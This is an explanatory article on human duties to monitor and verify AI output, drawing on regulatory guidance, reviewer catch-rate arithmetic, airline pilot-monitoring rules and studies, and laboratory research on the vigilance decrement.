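# Human Monitoring and Verification Duties for Reviewing AI Output

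## What a duty to check AI output consists of

A duty to review AI output requires a person to check what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Judges impose such duties on lawyers, employers write them into staff policies, and legislators attach them to systems that score job applicants or identify faces. The rules tend to use verbs like "review", "oversee" and "verify", which on their own leave most of the duty undefined.

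Suppose a rule requires a person to review an AI system's work, such as a letter to a customer, some code, or a recommendation to turn down a job applicant. The reviewer could read it through for sense, look up every fact in it, redo the work from scratch, or glance at the screen and click "approve", and could call any of these a review. The four differ greatly in the time and effort they take and in how many errors they are likely to find.

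### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means watching a process as it runs to notice and correct deviations. Someone heating milk monitors it by watching the pan and turning the gas down when the milk starts to rise. Verification means checking a finished output against a source independent of the system that produced it. A shopper verifies a receipt by comparing it with the prices on the shelves. Adding up the receipt again would not verify it, because the prices listed would still add up to the total even if the till had the wrong price for the cheese.

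The same distinction applies to work with AI. An AI agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal, carries them out with software tools and adjusts to the results. A programmer who watches an agent and halts it before it deletes the wrong folder is monitoring, as is an airline pilot who watches the instruments while a colleague flies. An accountant who compares an AI-written summary with the ledger is verifying. Asking a chatbot whether its own answer is correct is not verification. To reliably catch fabricated citations, such as references to court cases that do not exist, a reviewer needs to check a source outside the chatbot.

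A monitor has to keep up with the process and be able to step in. They also have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, which people are bad at. A verifier can work more slowly and go back over doubtful points, but the check comes late. If an agent has already paid out a refund, the verifier can find the loss but not prevent it.

Much of the research literature uses "oversight" for both monitoring and verification. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring "the operation and output" of a system and intervening when necessary. That is reasonable as a general definition, but it does not specify what the overseer should compare the output with. Legislation can leave the same gap. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, requires providers to build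 high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can monitor their operation, override their output and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, it also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum uses. It does not specify what evidence they should use, so two officers looking at the same pair of photographs on the same screen might satisfy the wording, even though both relied only on what the system supplied.

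### Complacency, bias and rubber-stamping

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found it in both experts and novices when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome it.

Automation bias means following an automated system's output over other available evidence. It leads to errors of omission and commission, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, found both. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so switching the software off would have been a poor remedy. The *International AI Safety Report*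 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

Complacency and bias overlap, and the 2010 review traces both to attention. But a complacent reviewer fails to check the machine's output, while a biased one may accept it despite having contrary evidence.

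Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining it enough to find an error. The term applies whether the cause is complacency, an impossible workload, or a manager who wants the queue cleared. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in which a recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to (more than 30, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*) had believed that their tools only supported human decisions.

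### The parts of a review duty

The answers to seven questions show what a particular duty requires of people, and can be used to compare duties in settings as different as a cockpit and a law office.

1. Who reviews?
2. What do they check?
3. Against which independent evidence?
4. How much time do they get?
5. What authority do they have to stop the work?
6. What record do they keep?
7. Who answers for a miss?

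Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. One person may hold two roles, as when a radiologist both uses a diagnostic tool and acts as the check on it. Reviewers' competence can also fade with disuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that organisations periodically test how well their reviewers decide without the system's help.

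The scope of a check includes both how many outputs a reviewer examines and how much of each. A reviewer might see everything or only the risky part. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, easily reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact. This saves labour if the actions are sorted correctly, but no person will review an error in an action classed as low-risk.

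Independent evidence is the easiest part of the duty for a rule to leave out. Under the EDPS checklist, each output should come with a confidence score and a plain-language summary of the reasoning behind it. Both can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they aren't independent evidence if they come from the system under review. A high confidence score on a wrong answer may even be worse than no score. In the ICO's example of a review that counts, the recruiter reads every candidate's score, profile and interview responses, and also has access to other material such as CVs.

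The time a check requires is easier to quantify. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about errors in financial spreadsheets, cites a 1999 experiment by the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko in which students took about 45 minutes to inspect a sheet with some 20 distinct formulas, or a little over two minutes per formula. A manager who signs off such a sheet in five minutes has not done a comparable inspection. The EDPS proposes setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks while they are reviewing.

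A reviewer's authority is both formal and social. The ICO asks whether the reviewer can change the decision before it takes effect, and has the discretion and competence to do so. The EDPS adds a "stop-the-line" power, which lets the reviewer halt the whole system over a suspected fault without fear of reprisal. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues list more specific powers, including pausing a workflow, revoking an agent's access to its tools and rolling back actions that have not yet become final.

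The EDPS wants organisations to log and analyse every override, but overrides happen only when the reviewer objects. When a reviewer approves a wrong output, the log shows an ordinary approval. Unless the entry also shows what the reviewer compared the output with, an auditor cannot tell whether the reviewer checked it carefully or approved it by reflex.

The last question is who is accountable when an error gets through, which might be the reviewer, the reviewer's employer, the firm that built the system, or some combination. The EDPS checklist calls for failures to trigger "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", which means looking for causes in the system and the working conditions as well as in the person. Gaube and colleagues point to arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also show that adding people can make responsibility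 less clear. When they tried their documentation template on a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

### Counting what gets through

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the errors in the output that the reviewer finds. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% finds 40 of the errors and misses 10, while a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% finds 20 and misses 30. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only human review, because both looked at all 1,000 outputs.

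Those two rates are within the range that people achieve. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a survey of research on human error, reports that individual software inspectors find 40% to 60% of the errors present and spreadsheet inspectors find 50% to 60%. Proofreaders catch roughly 85% to 95% of misspellings that do not form a word, but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live". The participants in these studies looked at every word, statement or formula. The figures concern mistakes made by people, so they are at best a rough guide to AI output, but the proofreading result suggests that errors in fluent text are easy to miss.

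If a second reviewer also catches 80% of errors, and the two miss errors independently, the second finds 8 of the 10 that the first let through, leaving 2. The chance that both miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

It is a strong assumption that two reviewers miss errors independently, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors are plain and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 10 are subtle and each reviewer catches only 20%. Each reviewer still catches 80% of the errors overall (38 plain and 2 subtle). On average, 0.1 plain errors (40 × 0.05 × 0.05) and 6.4 subtle ones (10 × 0.8 × 0.8) get past both reviewers. That total of 6.5 is more than three times the 2 errors (50 × 0.2 × 0.2) expected under independence. In the extreme case, both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, and the second catches nothing new.

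| Review of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong (illustrative) | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, catch rate 40% | 20 | 30 |
| One reviewer, catch rate 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Two reviewers at 80%, independent misses | 48 | 2 |
| Two reviewers at 80%, same subtle errors hard for both | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| Two reviewers at 80%, identical misses | 40 | 10 |

Panko's spreadsheet experiment shows the effect. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, the group figure would have been about 95%, since 0.37 cubed is 0.05. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of students who had worked alone, in every possible group of three, and got a similar average of 81%. It also notes that Panko's groups gained only by pooling the errors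 their members had already found separately, and found no new ones through discussion. A second reviewer therefore helps most when they work from different evidence or have a different background, and so miss different errors.

The catch rate leaves out false alarms. If the 80% reviewer also rejects 4% of the 950 sound outputs, 38 good items are sent back alongside the 40 bad ones. Somebody reading the log sees 78 overrides but cannot work out the catch rate, because the log does not record how many errors there were to begin with. To measure it, Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known-bad outputs into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. This measures performance only on the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. For real past cases, Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge the items again with ample time, then comparing the result with what reviewers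 caught under their normal load.

### The volume of work in 2026

Agents have made these calculations more urgent. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described organisations that already used agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live products. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, have several coding agents write much of its code in parallel, and large retailers run pricing systems that change prices automatically many times a day. Reid and colleagues identify agents' ability to work faster than humans can review as a main cause of "oversight saturation", in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

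If the system in the example produced 10,000 outputs with the same share of errors, 500 would be wrong. To miss no more than 10 of them, reviewers would have to catch 98%, which is higher than any of the human rates above. At six minutes per output, the review would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or bringing in more reviewers.

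The EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that would spell out the requirements were late. The Act's rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

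## The pilot monitoring role in airline cockpits

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Pilots commonly swap roles between flights, so a captain, who commands the aircraft, spends some flights monitoring the first officer. Regulators have described the monitoring job in detail, and researchers have sat in cockpits and counted how many errors pilots catch.

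### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a working group from airlines, unions, manufacturers and US government agencies, criticises the term for describing only what the pilot does not do. In the early 2000s, US Airways, a pilots' union and NASA researchers pressed the industry to treat monitoring as a defence against error. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration added guidance on monitoring to its circular on standard operating procedures, the written and tested procedures that all of an airline's pilots follow. Many airlines then renamed the role "pilot monitoring" and wrote at least some monitoring duties into their manuals.

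The change did not solve the problem. In February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 lost 50 knots of airspeed in 22 seconds on its approach in New York State, and the crew failed to recognise the loss. The aircraft stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crew's failure to recognise the loss of speed to a breakdown in both pilots' monitoring. It also faulted Colgan for not giving pilots specific training in monitoring, although the company's guidance mentioned it.

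In November 2013 the FAA issued a rule that made monitoring a legal duty and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. The current text, *Pilot monitoring* (2024), codified at 14 CFR 121.544, requires any pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out monitoring duties "as appropriate", following the procedures in the airline's own manual. This leaves each airline to define the duty, which will be vague if its manual is vague.

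Airlines writing that manual can consult the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), Advisory Circular (AC) 120-71B. By its own terms, the circular "is not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation". It describes one acceptable way to write procedures, and its recommendations bind pilots only if their airline adopts them.

In February 2022, the FAA's *Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022) invited comments on draft guidance, and in November the agency issued the final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), or AC 120-123. The circular treats monitoring as one part of managing the flight path, alongside flying by hand, managing automation and managing the aircraft's energy. The FAA still listed it as active in October 2025. The agency amended section 121.544 in June 2024, and the text no longer includes the 2019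 deadline. In July 2026, the section still appeared in the eCFR's *Operating Requirements*, the official online edition of the airline rules.

### What the monitoring pilot does

Chapter 6 of AC 120-71B sets out how the two pilots should divide the work. The pilot flying stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on. If something else needs that pilot's attention, the two swap roles by assigning and accepting control aloud and going over the state of the aircraft. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the aircraft's current and projected path, its energy (which depends on its speed and height), and instructions from air traffic control.

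Noticing a deviation helps only if somebody corrects it, so the circular asks each airline to decide in advance how large a deviation must be before the monitor speaks, which callouts to make, and when to take over. A callout is a scripted statement that a pilot must make at a set point or when the aircraft passes a limit the airline has chosen. The airline's procedures should also cover "what to say, how to say it, when to say it", and how assertively to speak.

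The circular gives the example of an aircraft that is too high as it comes in to land:

1. The pilot monitoring looks at the instrument that compares the aircraft's position with the glidepath, the sloping line down to the runway. The scale has dots on it, and the aircraft is one dot above the line.
2. The pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high".
3. The pilot flying replies "correcting" and promptly brings the aircraft back to the glidepath.
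4. If the pilot flying does not respond, the pilot monitoring challenges again.
5. If there is still no response, and safety calls for it, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", becomes the pilot flying and abandons the landing.

This exchange makes it easier to speak up. The call is a measurement that the other pilot can check, so it sounds less like a criticism of the flying. The reply shows that the pilot flying has heard and is acting. Silence may mean that the pilot flying is overloaded, or has become incapacitated without any obvious sign. The circular also suggests considering a takeover when two challenges bring no correction, so saying "correcting" without acting does not meet the challenge. A monitor who takes over can go around, climbing away to try again, instead of having to rescue the landing.

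Pilots say "I have control" to make it clear who is flying. The NASA review *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the example of Flash Airlines Flight 604, which crashed into the sea in 2004 while both pilots were trying to control it.

The pilot flying also challenges the pilot monitoring. At some airlines, the pilot monitoring sets the autopilot's targets while the pilot flying steers by hand. If the pilot monitoring makes a wrong entry, the pilot flying should name the error and the correction, as in the circular's example "arm approach, please".

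#### Checking what the automation is doing

An autopilot has many modes, such as holding a heading or descending at a fixed rate, and a crew that misunderstands the active mode may be surprised by what the aircraft does next. The FAA recommends a structured method for mode changes and cites "verbalize, verify, and monitor" as one that airlines use. The pilots say what is changing, check that the change has registered, and watch what the aircraft does.

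The Flight Safety Foundation's guide breaks down a simple case: air traffic control asks for a new heading while the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back to the controller, and the two pilots confirm it with each other. The pilot flying turns a knob to the new heading, and both check the number. The pilot flying then selects the mode that makes the autopilot follow that heading, and both check the flight mode annunciator, the display that shows which mode is active. Finally, both watch the flight instruments to confirm that the aircraft is turning, because the earlier checks show only that they gave the autopilot the right instruction.

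Pilots often fail to check the annunciator. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study in which Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of experienced pilots. The pilots failed to check the annunciator in about a third of mode changes. During one climb, the experimenters made it show the wrong mode. Two-thirds of the pilots looked directly at it, but none reported the error, although the experimenters had told them to report anything abnormal.

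The displays can also be wrong, so the circular advises pilots to keep looking for other evidence that confirms or contradicts them. For example, pilots can compare the aircraft's performance with what its known pitch and power settings should produce, a check that does not rely on a single display.

#### Training

The circular recommends training pilots to recognise signs that a colleague is struggling, such as falling silent, fixating on one problem or missing required callouts. It also recommends that pilots practise challenging each other at different levels of assertiveness and show that they can predict what the automation will do next.

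### When to monitor hardest

No pilot can watch everything with equal care for a whole flight. The Flight Safety Foundation therefore divides a flight into areas of vulnerability, based on how likely and how serious a deviation from the flight path would be. In the more vulnerable areas, both pilots should check their instruments more often and do less other work.

| Vulnerability | Examples | Other work |
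|---|---|---|
| Low | Level cruise; standing on a taxiway with the brakes set | Either pilot may do it, but not both at once |
| Medium | Most of a climb or descent; taxiing away from active runways | Short, essential tasks only, usually by the pilot monitoring |
| High | Final approach; the last 1,000 feet before levelling off; changes of course or speed; crossing a runway | None if it can wait; otherwise the pilot monitoring does it |

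The guide's rule of thumb is to look often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes serious. In level cruise, that means scanning about as often as a pilot would when flying straight and level by hand. The guide gives no number of glances per minute because no such figure exists. A crew can sometimes reduce its vulnerability, for example by stopping the aircraft during taxi and setting the parking brake before dealing with a distracting problem.

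The working group also analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors from pilots at a major US airline. About two thirds of the errors occurred during climb, descent, approach or landing. This supports concentrating monitoring effort in those phases, although pilots do not report every error and cannot report those they never notice.

The scheme gives the pilot monitoring any task that cannot wait while the aircraft is in a highly vulnerable area, so that the pilot flying can concentrate on flying. The monitor also talks to controllers, runs checklists and updates the flight computer. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that the monitor will sometimes have no attention left for the flight path.

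Badly timed procedures can make this worse, even when pilots follow them correctly. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement whenever an aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. Crews were also likely to be changing radio frequencies and receiving new altitudes from controllers around that height, so the announcement occupied one pilot just when both needed to follow what was happening. The airline dropped the requirement when it reviewed its procedures.

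### How often pilots catch deviations

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit's spare seat and tried to record every deviation from the airline's procedures, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight. Individual flights had between 1 and 38.

Dismukes and Berman sorted these into deviations in monitoring, checklist use, and "primary" procedures such as flying the aircraft, setting up its systems and programming the automation. They then counted how many the crew or somebody else had caught and corrected.

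| Type of deviation | Observed | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures | 314 | 111 | 35.4% |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14.4% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 5.6% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 17.9% |

Of the deviations that were corrected, the pilot who had made the deviation caught 17%, the other pilot caught 63%, and others, such as air traffic controllers, caught 19%. The other pilot's catches that led to a correction made up only about 11% of all the deviations Berman recorded.

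The monitoring deviations were 211 late or missing callouts, 113 skipped checks, and 67 failures to watch the aircraft's state or position. Crews corrected one of the 113 skipped checks but 14 of 18 errors on the panel that controls the autopilot. An error on that panel tends to show up in what the aircraft does, while a skipped check usually has no visible effect because the item was nearly always set correctly anyway.

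Many of the missing callouts were "1,000 feet to go", which the monitor makes as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed it about a third of the time. The monitor has only a few seconds to make the call before an automatic chime sounds, and the chime often came first. Dismukes and Berman suggest that automation complacency may be one reason for the missed calls, since the chime is highly reliable. But if the crew has set up the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a monitor who is waiting for it will miss the error the callout is meant to catch.

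#### Rank and silence

Captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, more than double the 12.1% that first officers pointed out when captains were flying. Both rates are low. When the pilot monitoring made the deviation, the pilot flying responded less than 10% of the time, whether the captain or the first officer was flying.

Berman could not tell whether first officers had failed to notice the captains' deviations or had noticed and kept quiet. Simulator studies by other researchers suggest that both happen. Pilots in those studies most often said they had not challenged an error because it seemed too minor, and next most often because they had not noticed it. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint and were less likely to speak up if it would embarrass the captain.

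The paper is sympathetic to pilots who let small things pass. A first officer who objects to everything may create a tense cockpit, and a captain who does the same may discourage the first officer from talking. But a pilot cannot always tell at the time which errors will matter.

#### How much the figures prove

The 18% figure is low partly because Berman recorded even trivial deviations. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier observational study in which crews caught 36% of errors and a simulator study in which they detected and managed 63%, but neither is likely to have included as many trivial deviations. In a sample of 31 of Berman's flights, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while about 9% put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or an incorrect system setting. Crews also had a huge number of opportunities to deviate, with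 197 challenges and responses in one airline's checklists alone. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities.

The method was also limited by having only one observer on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. Berman could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not exactly where the pilot was looking. Because the study counted corrections, an error that a pilot noticed but deliberately ignored was recorded as uncaught. The 18% figure therefore probably understates how many errors pilots notice, but it is a more reliable measure of how many they correct, and the study calls it "disquieting".

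Berman also saw monitoring work well. Before take-off on one flight, the captain failed to engage the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The first officer noticed as the aircraft accelerated down the runway and switched the autothrottle on. On another flight, the first officer heard a ground controller give a different aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two aircraft face to face, and challenged the instruction at once.

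### Why telling pilots to concentrate does not work

The review by Mumaw and colleagues concludes that pilots cannot sustain attention on the flight path throughout their time on duty, so telling them to stay vigilant will not be effective. Psychologists have found that performance on a task requiring sustained attention can decline within 15 minutes, while a US pilot's duty day can last up to 14 hours. Pilots' minds also wander, interruptions distract them, and stress and fatigue narrow what they notice.

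Eye-tracking researchers have not found a pattern of scanning the whole flight deck that distinguishes experts. Mumaw and colleagues propose instead that skilled pilots keep a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing and what it should do next. They use it to decide where to look and roughly what to expect there. For instance, a pilot who knows there is a strong tailwind will expect trouble losing height in time and will check the descent early. When a reading surprises them, they look for the reason.

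Pilots who have checked the wing flaps hundreds of times and always found them set correctly can easily overlook a wrong setting because they expect to see the right one. Before Spanair Flight 5022 took off in 2008, its crew used the appropriate checklist but failed to notice that the flaps were in the wrong position. A system failure had disabled the warning that might have stopped them, and the aircraft crashed shortly after leaving the ground.

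If monitoring depends on expectations, pilots can prepare for it. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that crews discuss what they want the aircraft to do, what might interfere, which instruments to watch, and how large a deviation should prompt the monitor to speak. They present this as a potentially useful approach to training. It has a practical advantage over a general instruction to be vigilant because a monitor who has agreed on a limit knows when to speak.

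Pilots also need to find out when their monitoring has slipped. A pilot can tell a landing was clumsy when the plane bounces, but a missed check usually has no consequences, so bad habits can develop unnoticed. Dismukes and Berman suggest that during simulator training an instructor could quietly ask one pilot to make an error and see whether the other catches it. Reid and colleagues' proposal to plant bad AI outputs in a reviewer's queue works on the same principle.

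### Inadequate monitoring in accidents

In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. As Mumaw and colleagues recount, the board identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or to challenge. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). About three quarters of the 70 were failures to catch an error the board considered a cause of the accident.

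The first officer was monitoring in 80% of those accidents, compared with 62% of the time on Berman's flights. The comparison is loose, because the flights were decades apart and captains may choose to fly the harder legs themselves, but it fits the evidence that first officers find it hard to challenge captains.

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that inadequate monitoring and cross-checking featured in 63% of the approach and landing accidents in a 1998 study. Two reviews covered accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. One found monitoring problems in half of 24 accidents, and the other in 31 of 108, or 29%.

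None of these percentages measures how much protection monitoring provides. Accident investigators do not see the flights that landed safely after a monitor caught an error. Monitoring lapses are also common on safe flights, where Berman recorded an average of 6.5 per flight. The accident reports used in the NTSB study contained too little information to distinguish monitors who missed an error from those who saw it and said nothing.

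Comparisons between ordinary flights avoid some of these problems. In line operations safety audits, observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and rate the crew's performance. In an archive of more than 15,000 such observations, crews rated "poor" for monitoring before take-off averaged 2.1 mismanaged errors, compared with 0.7 for crews rated "good". The Foundation cautions that fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The same observers also recorded the errors, so seeing a crew mishandle one may have led them to give that crew a lower rating.

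### What the role needs in order to work

The monitoring role relies on a trained peer, independent instruments, scripted speech and the authority to take over. Modern cockpits provide all four to some degree, and Berman's observations show how each can fall short.

The pilot monitoring can judge the flying because they are also qualified to fly. But even qualified pilots need to learn to work together. Crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots coordinate better and grow more comfortable challenging each other as they spend more time together. They recommend a briefing that some captains already give, in which the captain begins by saying "I expect I will make errors on this flight" and tells the first officer to point them out.

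Independent instruments let the monitoring pilot check the aircraft without relying on what the other pilot says. Each pilot has an altimeter, for example, and procedures require the crew to compare the two. But a second pilot, like any second reviewer, adds most by looking where the first does not. Mumaw and colleagues found that monitoring pilots overall distribute their gaze much as flying pilots do, and recommended that the two complement each other more.

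A script helps most when it specifies the monitor's exact words. On Berman's 60 flights, no monitor made a call such as "twenty knots fast" to tell the pilot flying how far an approach was outside its limits. The airlines did not require such calls, but Dismukes and Berman recommended that they consider requiring them, partly because a specific number makes it easier for a first officer to challenge a captain. The FAA later used a callout of this kind, "1-dot high", as an example.

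Giving the monitoring pilot authority is harder than providing a script. An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. Airlines require crews to go around if the approach is not stable by a set height. On Berman's flights, 11 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews stabilised the aircraft before the final limit, and one went around as the rules required. The other eight continued and landed. All eight aircraft became stable before touching down, one of them only 200 feet above the ground.

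The monitors on those approaches omitted some callouts even though the rules required them. Dismukes and Berman hold the airlines partly responsible. They argue that when an airline demands strict compliance but also presses its pilots to save fuel and arrive on time, the pilots learn to treat the limit as a formality.

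## Laboratory studies of lapses in sustained attention

Psychologists began studying monitoring failures during the Second World War. British aircrews searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips on their radar screens the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

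### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white dial and a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. Participants had to report when the pointer skipped a step. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break.

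Participants began to miss more skips after the first half-hour. Those who kept watching did not recover, but the 30-minute break restored performance completely. Psychologists call the fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports a loss of about 10 percent after 30 minutes and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours, though Shalev describes the decrement as drastic. In later experiments, performance typically reached its lowest level within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15.

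Mackworth also tried encouragement. One group waited for a telephone message during a two-hour watch, and after an hour a caller urged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as a helpful interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted the watch and urged more effort, so this result doesn't show which of the two helped. But another group, whom Mackworth told in advance to be on high alert during a particular part of the watch, did no better. This fits NASA's later finding that exhortation does little for pilots. Feedback on performance did help. Noyes, in a history of the subject, reports that shorter working periods also helped, as did amphetamines for a short time.

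### Boredom and depleted effort

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching for a rare event is demanding and depletes the mental resources it needs. Psychologists had long assumed that it took little effort and that people did it badly because the monotony bored them, lowering their arousal or letting their minds wander.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* cites evidence that people report feeling more distressed and less engaged after vigilance tasks, especially harder ones. Ultrasound measurements also show that blood flow in the brain changes as detection declines. Low arousal alone does not explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful, although *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* credits newer theories of mind-wandering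 with overcoming this difficulty.

The two accounts differ on what should happen when the task gets harder. Extra demands should make the decline worse if people run out of mental resources, but might keep them engaged if they are bored. Experimenters have found both patterns. In one experiment described in the National Academies chapter, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal onwards. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case. A break is therefore a safer remedy than extra work, which helps some people but overloads others.

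### Worse judgement or greater reluctance

A reviewer who catches fewer errors may have become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, or may notice the same signs of trouble as before but be less willing to act on them. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, by counting false alarms as well as catches.

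In this theory a hit is an error that the reviewer reports, a miss is an error that gets through, and a false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer reports as wrong. The hit rate is the same thing as the catch rate. Each output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies from one output to the next, following one bell curve for sound outputs and another, centred higher, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer reports an error. One common measure of it is c:

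d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 4% becomes −1.75. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to report an error.

The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 4% of the sound outputs, has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.75), or 2.59. A month later, the reviewer's catch rate on a similar batch has fallen to 60%. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

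| Reviewer's condition (illustrative) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 | 40 | 38 |
| Less willing to report | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 | 30 | about 10 |
| Less able to tell | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 | 30 | 114 |

An employer who counted only missed errors could not tell whether a reviewer was reluctant to flag errors or had become less able to detect them. A reluctant reviewer may need feedback, or a manager who doesn't complain about every delay, while a reviewer who has become less able to detect errors may need rest, training or better evidence to check against.

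Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether reduced sensitivity or greater reluctance to respond causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people became more reluctant to respond as a watch went on, but no less sensitive. Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis in which sensitivity declined in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, a much more general loss than earlier reviewers had found.

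In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity could be a statistical artefact. Participants in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, so their false-alarm rate can barely fall. If they become more reluctant to report a target, they score fewer hits but about the same number of false alarms, and their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and gave some of them lures, which were words for animals without four legs. When the researchers analysed only the targets and the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the growing reluctance remained.

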